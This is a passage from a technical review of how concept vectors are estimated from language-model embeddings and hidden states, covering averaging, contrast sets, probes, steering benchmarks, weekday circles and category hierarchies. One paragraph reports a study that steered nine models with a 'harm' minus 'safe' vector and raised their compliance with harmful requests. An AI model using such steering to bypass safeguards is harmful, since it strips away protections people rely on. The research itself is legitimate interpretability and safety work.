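n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

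independent words would. With ρ = 0.1, a set of 100 words is worth about nine, and no set is worth more than ten. Repeated spellings such as "radio" are an extreme case, because each repeated entry adds nothing new.

### An attribute the words share

A small example shows how much a shared attribute can matter. Let each word's vector be

w = s + 0.5c + e,

where s is the concept, c is another attribute that all the words have, and e is different for each word. All these parts are perpendicular, and s, c and e have length one. The average of n words is s + 0.5c plus a leftover of length 1/√n, so its cosine with s is

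1 / √(1 + 0.25 + 1/n).

The table compares this with the same calculation when the words do not share c.

| Words averaged | Cosine with s, attribute shared | Cosine with s, no shared attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.816 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| No limit | 0.894 | 1 |

The average of words with the shared attribute stays at least 27 degrees from the concept's direction, however many words are included. Averaging four words without that attribute gives as good a direction as averaging an unlimited number with it.

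Comparing each word with the average of the others, as Park and colleagues did with their word pairs, does not reveal this error. In the example, a new word of the same kind has a cosine of 0.745 with the average of very many others, but only 0.667 with s. The cosine with the average is higher because the average and the new word both contain c. A high held-out score shows that the words share something, but only a comparison with words that have c and lack s can show that it is the concept.

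The distinction between a stable answer and a correct one also appears in work on image models. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied vectors computed from a set of concept examples and N random ones. They proved, for several methods including a simple difference of averages, that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N if the concept examples stay the same, so the typical error falls as 1/√N, as in the lemma. In one test on an image classifier, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", ten independent runs per setting followed this pattern.

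In Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem, the error is the distance to a limit direction that depends on the examples. The theorem does not establish that this direction is the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that found that vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. So a researcher can get nearly the same vector on every run from one dataset and a quite different vector from another.

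### What gets averaged in

Words chosen for one attribute may share another that often occurs with it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed concept vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs from the activations of two image classifiers. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had similar vectors, while those for "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely occur together, pointed in roughly opposite directions. Steering an image generator with the vector for "necktie" could also add a mustache. Although these are image models, the problem comes from the choice of examples, so sets of words should have it too. If many of the words chosen for "female" are "queen", "princess" and "duchess", their average will also contain "royal".

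Grammatical properties are harder to keep out of the average because the words in a synset mostly share them. Each WordNet synset has a single part of speech, and dictionary forms are mostly uninflected, so a noun synset consists largely of singular nouns. If token vectors encode these shared properties, the average keeps them in full, however many words the synset has.

Word frequency and length in tokens are correlated because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces. The average over a synset of technical terms would therefore partly represent "rare word", and the first column of an average frame would come mostly from word fragments. In LLaMA-2, the concept frequent⇒infrequent overlaps with unrelated concepts, so frequency is a plausible contaminant in that model. Language and spelling can also affect the average if a synset consists mostly of Spanish words or words ending in "ism".

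Whether a shared attribute counts as contamination depends on the concept. Every car is a vehicle, so "vehicle" arguably belongs in the vector for "car", but "noun" does not, and averaging does not separate the two.

Averaging can also erase a concept that the model represents well if the examples aren't grouped the way the model groups them. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A black piece is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so an average over black pieces on all turns would mix opposite values and largely cancel them.

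### Words with several senses

Because a word has the same frame in every synset it belongs to, two synsets that contain the same words have the same concept frame. In the English part of WordNet 3.0, bank.n.01 is sloping land beside water and bank.n.04 is a row of similar objects, but both contain only "bank", so their English concept frames are identical. Adding words from other languages can separate them only if those languages use different words for the two meanings.

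In larger synsets, unrelated extra senses tend to cancel. If "bank" is one of ten words and the other nine have no financial sense, the average contains only a tenth of that sense. Extra senses that the words share do not cancel. "Chicken", "turkey", "duck" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or a meat, so an average built to represent "farm animal" would also contain "food". This shared sense corresponds to attribute c in the earlier example, and adding more words of this kind will not remove it.

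Hidden states can separate the senses, but only if the clue comes before the word. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model computes the same hidden state at "bar" in both sentences. An average of hidden states from ordinary text, where the clue often comes later, will therefore still include unresolved senses. The alternative is to write a context for each sense, which adds work and brings in whatever else those contexts share.

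### Subtracting a contrast set

The usual remedy is to average a second set of examples that lack the concept and subtract it:

d = (average of the examples with the concept) − (average of the examples without it).

Subtracting the average vector of one set of words from that of another gives the difference of means. Any attribute that is equally strong in both sets cancels, whether or not the researcher has thought of it. Park and colleagues' average over counterfactual pairs is a difference of means in which each word has a matched partner.

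Suppose the contrast words have the form 0.5c + e, so that they share the attribute but lack the concept. With 100 words on each side, the difference between the two averages has a cosine of 0.990 with s, compared with 0.891 for the plain average. With four words on each side, both cosines are 0.816. Subtraction removes c but adds the noise of the second set, so in this example it makes the vector worse when there are fewer than four words on each side. This matters for WordNet, where many English synsets are that small.

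The contrast set also has to contain the attribute. If it consists of random words in which c averages to zero, the subtraction leaves 0.5c in place. If the contrast words have c at full strength, the difference contains −0.5c, an equally large error in the opposite direction. Choosing a good contrast set therefore requires some idea of what the examples might share.

Matching each word with a control of the same language, part of speech, length and frequency balances these properties more reliably, but it excludes words that have no suitable control. Some concepts also have no natural opposite to match with. Lee and colleagues point out that counterfactual pairs are hard to extend to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is not obvious which word differs from "herbivore" only in being about meat.

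Weighting keeps all the words in the average. Suppose a synset has 80 Spanish words and 20 Thai ones. Giving each Thai word four times the weight of a Spanish one makes the two languages count equally, but the average then depends heavily on 20 words. If the noise is independent, the weighted average is as noisy as an unweighted average of 64 words. No choice of weights reduces an attribute that every word has.

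### Forcing concepts apart

Erogullari and colleagues tried to correct the vectors after computing them. They started with a method that predicts a model's activations from labels for whether an input has the attribute. With labels of +1 and −1, this gives exactly half the difference of means, so the overlap between their vectors is also evidence about difference of means. Faces without a beard also have fewer neckties, so using them as the contrast set is not enough to separate "beard" from "necktie".

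Training then adjusted all the vectors together, with a penalty for every pair that was not perpendicular. After 300 rounds, the vectors were almost perpendicular and only slightly worse at detecting their own attributes. A weak penalty leaves the overlap in place, and a very strong one produces perpendicular vectors that may have nothing to do with the concepts.

Even a well-chosen penalty cannot identify which of two overlapping vectors is wrong. Suppose the correct vectors for two concepts are s and c, which are perpendicular and of unit length, and the estimates are s + 0.5c and c. The estimates are 63 degrees apart. Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular halves the error in the first, from 27 to 13 degrees, but turns the second, which was correct, 13 degrees away from c. If the model represents two concepts with overlapping directions, as it might for "car" and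 "vehicle", making the vectors perpendicular distorts both.

### What a trained probe does differently

A linear probe also compares examples with and without a concept, but it learns the weights that best separate them, which may differ from the concept's direction. Suppose the first number in each hidden state is the strength of the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and the second number is the unrelated quantity alone. The concept changes only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). The difference of means gives this direction if the unrelated quantity has the same average in both sets. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the unrelated quantity, so its weights are (1, −1).

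Those weights recover the concept perfectly, but they are a poor choice for steering because adding (1, −1) to a hidden state also changes the unrelated quantity. A probe is also affected by shared attributes, since it uses c whenever that helps separate the examples.

### Detecting and steering compared

The most useful comparison of these methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested them at two layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of them with the concept. The benchmark's difference of means averages the hidden states at all tokens of these passages, including the many tokens with no direct connection to the concept.

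The detection test measured how well each method recognised passages that contain the concept. To test steering, the researchers added the concept's vector to the hidden states while the model answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

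| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation among examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions from a model's hidden states without labels. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.)

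The difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method, with no significant difference between it, the probe and ReFT-r1. The method in the last row subtracts the average of the positive examples and keeps the direction in which they differ most. It therefore discards the average that the difference of means relies on, and it detected concepts far less well.

The detection test also included hard negatives, which are passages that use a related word in another sense, such as "bank" meaning a financial institution when the concept is about rivers. The high scores suggest that hidden-state averages work reasonably well for words with multiple senses. However, a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, reached 0.914. Most of the task can evidently be solved from vocabulary alone, so the test can show little about what the hidden states add.

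The training data probably contain a shared attribute too. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the passages without it. The positive passages also came from a single genre, such as text or code, and the negative ones from a mixture. Differences in style and genre could therefore be part of every difference of means in the study. The hard negatives partly control for this in the detection test, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those as well. The problem would go away if the same model wrote both training sets from the same instructions.

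In steering, the difference of means scored more than twice as high as the probe, although the two were equally good at detection. That fits the argument that a probe's weights may point away from the concept. But ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, and asking the model to include the concept worked best. The difference of means steered better from the earlier of the two layers in each model, scoring 0.297 against 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.158 in the larger.

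Lee and colleagues separate two claims that correspond to these tests: that a concept can be read from a representation, and that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Shared attributes are one reason a vector can do well on the first test and badly on the second. If c nearly always accompanies s in the test passages, a vector containing both will detect s easily. Steering with the same vector adds one unit of c to the text for every two units of s, and the added c may make the answer less fluent or less relevant. No one has measured how much of the gap this explains, and much of it may come from the steering method itself.

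### Whether better labels change the ranking

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark understated how well sparse autoencoders perform because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features with tags such as "baseball" from eleven Stack Exchange forums, by checking which features were active in posts with each tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tested them at two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had in the original study, but prompting still worked better.

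LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, well above the difference of means at either layer. But the comparison is indirect because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts and layers, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and did not test a difference of means on the same tags. Their concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original ones. Averages' lead over sparse autoencoders in 2025 therefore depends partly on labelling, and it is not known whether any of it would remain with good labels.

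They also found that the judging model sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that clearly matched the label. Such errors would lower every method's scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Both studies average or select directions in hidden states. The only published comparison of this kind for token vectors is the safety test by Valois and colleagues. They guided nine models with the contrast "harm" minus "safe" on 500 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 66.1% of requests without guidance, 71.2% with single-token vectors and 76.8% with concept frames. Frames had the larger effect in eight of the nine models, but Gemma 2 9B accounts for almost two fifths of their total advantage over single-token vectors.

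The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it contained no refusal phrase or repetition loop, so an off-topic answer could also count. As with the bias measurements, a control with unrelated frames would show how much of the effect depends on the concept. Averaging all the tokens of the same multi-token words would show how much depends on keeping the tokens in order.

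## Concepts that do not fit one direction

Averaging works best when words share a concept and otherwise differ at random. But the days of the week differ by their position in a cycle, and averaging them loses that order. Categories such as "animal" raise another problem, because their averages can form the predicted geometric patterns even if the words in a category have nothing in common.

### Seven days on a circle

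Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle. The hidden state for day d is then

w_d = c + r cos(2πd/7) a + r sin(2πd/7) b,

where c is the centre, r is the radius, and a and b are perpendicular vectors of length one. The cosines add up to zero over the week, and so do the sines, so the average of the seven vectors is c. This is a reasonable vector for "day of the week", but it is equally far from every day and can't tell Monday from Thursday.

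Averaging the differences between word pairs doesn't give a direction for "next day". The differences are Tuesday − Monday, Wednesday − Tuesday and so on, up to Monday − Sunday. Each day is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero wherever the model places the days. Leaving out one pair makes the average of the other six differences point in exactly the opposite direction to the missing one. The held-out test from the LLaMA-2 experiment would therefore give −1, the worst possible score, even though each step is the same turn of 51 degrees.

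A single direction can still detect a single day. Along the line from the centre to Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, but telling Tuesday from Sunday takes a second number because their scores are the same.

The average of two days can also point towards a different day. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies on the line from the centre of the circle to Tuesday, at 0.62 of the radius.

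### Finding the circles and testing them

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, so a two-dimensional "location" feature might be reducible. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because if the cosine is 0.62, the sine can only be 0.78 or −0.78.

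To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders. They grouped the resulting directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the result in two dimensions. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. When they scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility, the circles for days, months and years, which they had already spotted by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

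To test whether the models use the circle to answer, the researchers also intervened on it. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and trained a probe to find the circle in the hidden state at "Monday". They then moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane of the circle in those layers therefore contains most of the information the model needs about which day the prompt names.

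Mistral and Llama were only moderately good at the weekday questions, answering 31 and 29 of the 49 correctly, but they did much better on months, with 125 and 143 correct out of 144. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only eight weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. So a model can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

A model that answers well may still not use the circle for the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving a state around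 the circle changes which month enters the calculation and so would change the answer however the model does the sum.

### Whether anything lies between the days

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the state for Monday toward Sunday and "very late" moves it toward Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

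They reproduced the shifts in Llama, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When they moved a weekday's state halfway to the next day on a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by about a minute. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

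They also moved the state around the circle at constant speed in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as expected from seven separate states. This evidence is weaker than the time-of-day result, because part of the pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names. Gupta and colleagues also note that a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to look discrete, so the result may not apply to concepts such as colour.

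When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most of Llama's states stayed near the line from the centre to one of the days rather than falling in the gap between them. They moved inward along that line as the sentence became less certain. The average of two days is therefore a poor model of how Llama represents a choice between them.

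Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states for the same weekday in ordinary web text were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 times that of the circle. When they put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven states, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifts the states for all seven days together. Comparing days in matched contexts therefore removes a large error that an unmatched average would need many examples to reduce.

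### Categories as shapes

The original theory of concept vectors needs pairs such as king and queen, but "animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the theory to features such as "is an animal".

A feature such as "animal" can have a length as well as a direction. Let g(y) be the whitened unembedding vector of a token y, and ℓ the vector for "animal". In the ideal case, ℓ·g(y) has the same positive value for every animal word and is zero for every other word. Adding ℓ to a suitably transformed hidden state then raises the scores of all animal words equally, so they become more likely, but the odds of "dog" against "tiger" stay the same. The shared value must equal ‖ℓ‖², which fixes the length of ℓ.

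The estimator starts from the average m and covariance matrix C of the whitened vectors of the words in the category. It takes the direction

v = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖,

where C⁺ is a generalised inverse that also works when C has no ordinary inverse. It then sets ℓ = (v·m)v, so that the length of ℓ is the average projection of the words onto v.

Unlike the plain average, this estimator reduces attributes that vary within the category. Suppose the first number in each word's vector measures being an animal and the second measures being a pet, and the words have an average of (1, 1), with a variance of 0.01 in the first number and 1 in the second. The estimator gives about (1.01, 0.01), which nearly removes the pet component because animals differ so much in it. But it does not remove an unwanted attribute that all the words share. If every word in the category is a singular noun, "singular noun" has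 almost no variance, so the estimator favours it.

From these vectors, Park and colleagues build larger structures. A category with the values mammal, bird, fish and reptile becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the vectors for its values. A hierarchy becomes a set of right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

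ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for mammal is then the vector for animal plus a perpendicular vector. If animal is (1, 1, 0) and mammal is (1, 1, 1), their difference is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to animal. The vectors for animal and mammal have a cosine of 0.82, as expected for related concepts. Similar relations hold between differences, so moving from mammal to bird leaves "animal" unchanged.

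An earlier workshop version by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predicted a simplex, provided that for any mix of probabilities over the category, some context produces that mix. A simplex is a shape with as few corners as its dimension allows, such as a triangle in a plane or a tetrahedron in three dimensions. If the token vectors for the seven days lay on a circle, they would form a heptagon, which is a polytope but not a simplex. No hidden state could then make Monday and Thursday the two most likely days, because some day between them on the circle would always score higher than at least one of them. The two results do not conflict, because Engels and colleagues found circles in hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues' theory concerns the output vectors.

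Park and colleagues estimated vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts, less than 1% of the synsets in English WordNet, and reported that the predicted relations hold. But Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that the method handles only single-token words. A broad concept can still be estimated if all of its synset's own words span several tokens, because the method can use single-token words below it, such as the names of species for "animal". This works less well for narrow concepts, which have few words below them.

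### Right angles from random words

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same patterns where they should not appear. Golechha and colleagues kept the original code but replaced the WordNet concepts with two other sets. One was a hierarchy of emotions, in which they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The other was five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. Both sets produced right angles like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed polytopes. Animal categories still formed polytopes when the model's unembedding vectors were random numbers.

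The emotions are the weaker control. Opposites such as joy and sadness often fit the same sentence, so a product near zero is not clearly wrong for them. This explanation does not apply to the nonsense categories or the untrained vectors.

High dimension explains part of the result. Random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Whitening gives trained vectors the same property. By definition, the average of g(z)g(z)ᵀ over the vocabulary is the identity matrix after whitening, so for any token y,

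average over z of (g(y)·g(z))² = ‖g(y)‖².

The average squared length of the whitened vectors is d, the number of dimensions. If they all have about that length, the average squared cosine between pairs is about 1/d. In Gemma 2B, this again means a typical cosine of 0.02, whatever the model has learned. Particular pairs can still have high cosines, but a random pair will almost always look perpendicular.

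Polytopes arise even more easily by chance. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. Finding that four category vectors form a tetrahedron therefore provides almost no information. It is more informative to find that new words from each category lie near that category's corner.

High dimension alone doesn't explain the hierarchical relation, which requires two products to be equal. That comes from the way the categories are nested. Take six words with perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the parent P be the average of all six. The dot product of P with each of the words is 1/6. So is its dot product with the average of any three of them, C, and so is P·P. Therefore

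P · (C − P) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0.

The words need have nothing in common. A parent is perpendicular to the refinement of any child whose words it contains, as long as its dot product with each of its own words is the same. (Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point with sums instead of averages. With sums the relation fails, since a parent made of three words gives 1 − 3 = −2 for a child made of one. Averages repair the example.)

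Park replied to the critics on the forum LessWrong with two further baselines. Replacing each parent with a random one destroyed the right angles, which Park takes as evidence that they are not simply a consequence of high dimension. This is correct, but the baseline could hardly have come out differently. If a random parent R is unrelated to the child C, then R·C is near zero and

R · (C − R) ≈ −‖R‖².

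With vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of −0.71. The same would happen if the real categories were meaningless.

For the other baseline, Park's group shuffled the token vectors among the words. A child might then contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while its parent contains the same three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained. Both sides agree that shared membership is enough to produce them, and Park says that this is not the kind of hierarchy the group is interested in. The right angles in the main experiment are therefore not evidence that Gemma represents meaning hierarchically.

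To remove the effect, Park's group split the training data so that parent and child vectors would not come from the same words. With this split, the cosine should fall to about −0.71 for equal-sized groups of unrelated words, but stay near −0.07 if 100 words on each side share a real "animal" component equal in length to each word's individual part. The comparison is in effect a held-out test for a component that parent and child share, although that component could be something other than "animal".

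Choe and colleagues' conference slides (2025) for the paper also show a grid of cosines between the concept vectors beside a grid of distances in WordNet and a grid for shuffled vectors. Parents and children share words, so they have positive cosines even after shuffling. With random vectors, a child with 25 of its parent's 100 words would have a cosine of 0.5 with the parent. Siblings such as bird and fish share few or no words, so their entries are the informative ones. If siblings are more similar in the real grid than in the shuffled one, their similarity has to come from the trained vectors.

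### Hierarchy from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation with a sharper prediction. It starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text more often than they would by chance. On average, this excess falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy.

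Methods such as word2vec learn word vectors from these counts, and the dot products of the vectors approximate a matrix of normalised co-occurrence. For example, among the four words flower, tree, bird and fish, flower and tree are two steps apart, through "plant", and flower and bird are four steps apart, through "organism". In this example, the matrix entry is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for words two steps apart and 0.2 for words four steps apart. The numbers are made up, but any that decrease with distance give the same order. The matrix has the following independent patterns of variation, called eigenvectors.

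| Pattern | Strength (real hierarchy) | Strength (unrelated words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four words together | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 1 |
| Plants against animals | 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 | 1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Bird against fish | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

The broad split comes before the fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for the leading splits in larger symmetric trees whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. Unrelated words give no order, so this prediction can fail on random vectors. The right angles do not distinguish words in a tree from unrelated words, because in both cases every word has the same total similarity to the four words. The average of all four is therefore perpendicular to the refinement for plants or animals.

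They tested the prediction on word2vec vectors for many small subtrees of WordNet and on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, and reported the same order in both. They conclude that a model can show hierarchical geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy. That seems right, though a model could still use geometry that it acquired from word counts. To compare with Gemma, they kept only nouns that are single tokens in its vocabulary, so the result doesn't extend to multi-token words.

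Co-occurrence could also explain the circles. If the co-occurrence of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the patterns of variation in the co-occurrence matrix are cosine and sine waves, and the strongest pair can place the days on a circle. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that derives circles for the months in this way. The same process would then produce either a circle or a tree, depending on how the words are related in text.

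### Hierarchies of longer names

Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies that include names such as Babe Ruth, who belongs under "baseball player" and then "athlete". They used hidden states at the last token of each name, so the number of tokens did not matter. They predicted that a linear map could take the state for a child, such as Osaka, to the state for its parent, Japan.

They computed the map from the model. In a context such as "Osaka is part of", they measured how small changes in the state at "Osaka" affect the later state for the parent, and averaged over many examples. Running this map backwards from the parent's state gives a vector for "part of Japan" that they can compare with the states of cities. They learned a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area. To test whether the maps generalise, they held whole branches out of training. For places, they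 trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

One baseline was a plain average of the states of a parent's children, so the comparison tests averaging directly. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the share of children matched to the right parent. The steering score is the share of cases in which subtracting the true parent's vector and adding another parent's made the new parent the more likely answer.

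| Subject | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, learned map | Steering, average | Steering, learned map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The learned map outperformed the averages in every column, often by a wide margin. This result may overstate how weak averages are in general. If the averages were plain means with nothing subtracted, they would all contain whatever the states of people or companies have in common, making it harder to tell one parent from another. A difference of means would have been a stronger baseline. A trained linear classifier, which does use contrasts, scored between the two methods in every column, although it had seen some of the test data.

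Sakata and colleagues included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so the scores do not reflect gaps in its knowledge. There were still errors. For example, the model's state for "dolphin" matched "Cetacea", the order of whales and dolphins, but at the next level it matched "fish" instead of "mammal". The researchers also found that the hierarchical information occupies about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and that each subject has its own subspace with a similar internal structure. One vector per relation cannot capture this much structure, but the dimensions are few enough that a linear map can capture much of it.

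### Concepts as sets of attributes

An average represents a concept as a typical member, whereas *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines it by the attributes its members must have. A bird, for example, might be something that has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a word has the attribute if its projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. The words with a given attribute lie in a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the concept is the region where the half-spaces for all its attributes overlap.

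Concepts defined this way form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above both and a most general one below both. The paper proves that such a lattice exists in the model's vectors, but the proof adds little, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes yields a lattice, even one made by applying thresholds to random vectors. The evidence has to come from checking whether the attributes are right.

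The experiments used five areas of WordNet, and GPT-4o decided which attributes each concept has. For a term such as "German shepherd dog", Xiong averaged the final-layer hidden states over all its tokens, then over its synonyms. The method therefore covers multi-token words, although the average includes states computed before the model has read the whole term. Each attribute direction was a difference of means multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, as in several earlier methods.

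For animals in LLaMA 3.1 8B, this method recovered the attributes with an F1 score of 82.5 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for a baseline built from averages alone and 45.3 for random directions. The gap between the method and the averages was larger in Gemma 7B, at 83.2 against 50.1. Scores for events and cognition were lower, at 70% to 75%. Using the attributes to predict which concepts contain others gave 77.1 for animals in LLaMA, compared with 66.7 for averages. The random baseline makes these results more convincing than the polytope results, and they show again that a contrast and a covariance matrix improve on a plain average.

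The account of combining concepts is less convincing. Something that is both a bird and a swimmer must have the attributes of both, so its attribute score at each position should be the larger of the two concepts' scores. The published formula takes the smaller, which keeps only the attributes the concepts share. The definition requires this for the more general concept above them, so the two formulas appear to be swapped. The printed examples also raise doubts, because they give "horse", "pony" and "stallion" as the overlap of horse and zebra, and none of these is a zebra. The attribute and containment results do not use these formulas.

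### Token count and conceptual dimension

Word frames and weekday circles both use several vectors where the linear representation hypothesis uses one, but for unrelated reasons. A frame has several vectors because the tokenizer has split a word into several tokens, while a circle needs two dimensions because of how the days relate to one another.

The number of columns in a word's frame depends on its tokenization and need not match the number of dimensions in the concept. In all three models that Gupta and colleagues tested, every weekday name is a single token. Each day's frame therefore has one column, and so does the concept frame for the week, which is a rescaled average of the seven token vectors. That single column cannot represent a circle, although the concept has two-dimensional structure. LLaMA-2 splits "northeastern" into four tokens, which gives the word a four-column frame,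 but nothing about the concept requires four dimensions. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might reduce the frame to one column without changing what the word means.

Adding longer words would not help the frame represent the cycle. Including Finnish day names that a tokenizer splits would give the concept frame a second column, but that column would average the names' second tokens. Testing whether multi-token day names lie on the same circle as English ones would require looking at hidden states, and no such test appears to have been published.

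Any two perpendicular vectors in the plane of the circle describe it equally well, as long as we update the coordinates of each day. But the columns of a word frame can't be replaced in this way, since even swapping them turns "admit" into "mitad".

Estimating a circle for the days of the week also requires subtracting their average and keeping the two directions along which they differ most. A similar method did badly at detecting concepts in *AxBench* because it discarded the average. For days of the week, the average identifies the category and the variation around it identifies the day, so a complete description needs both.
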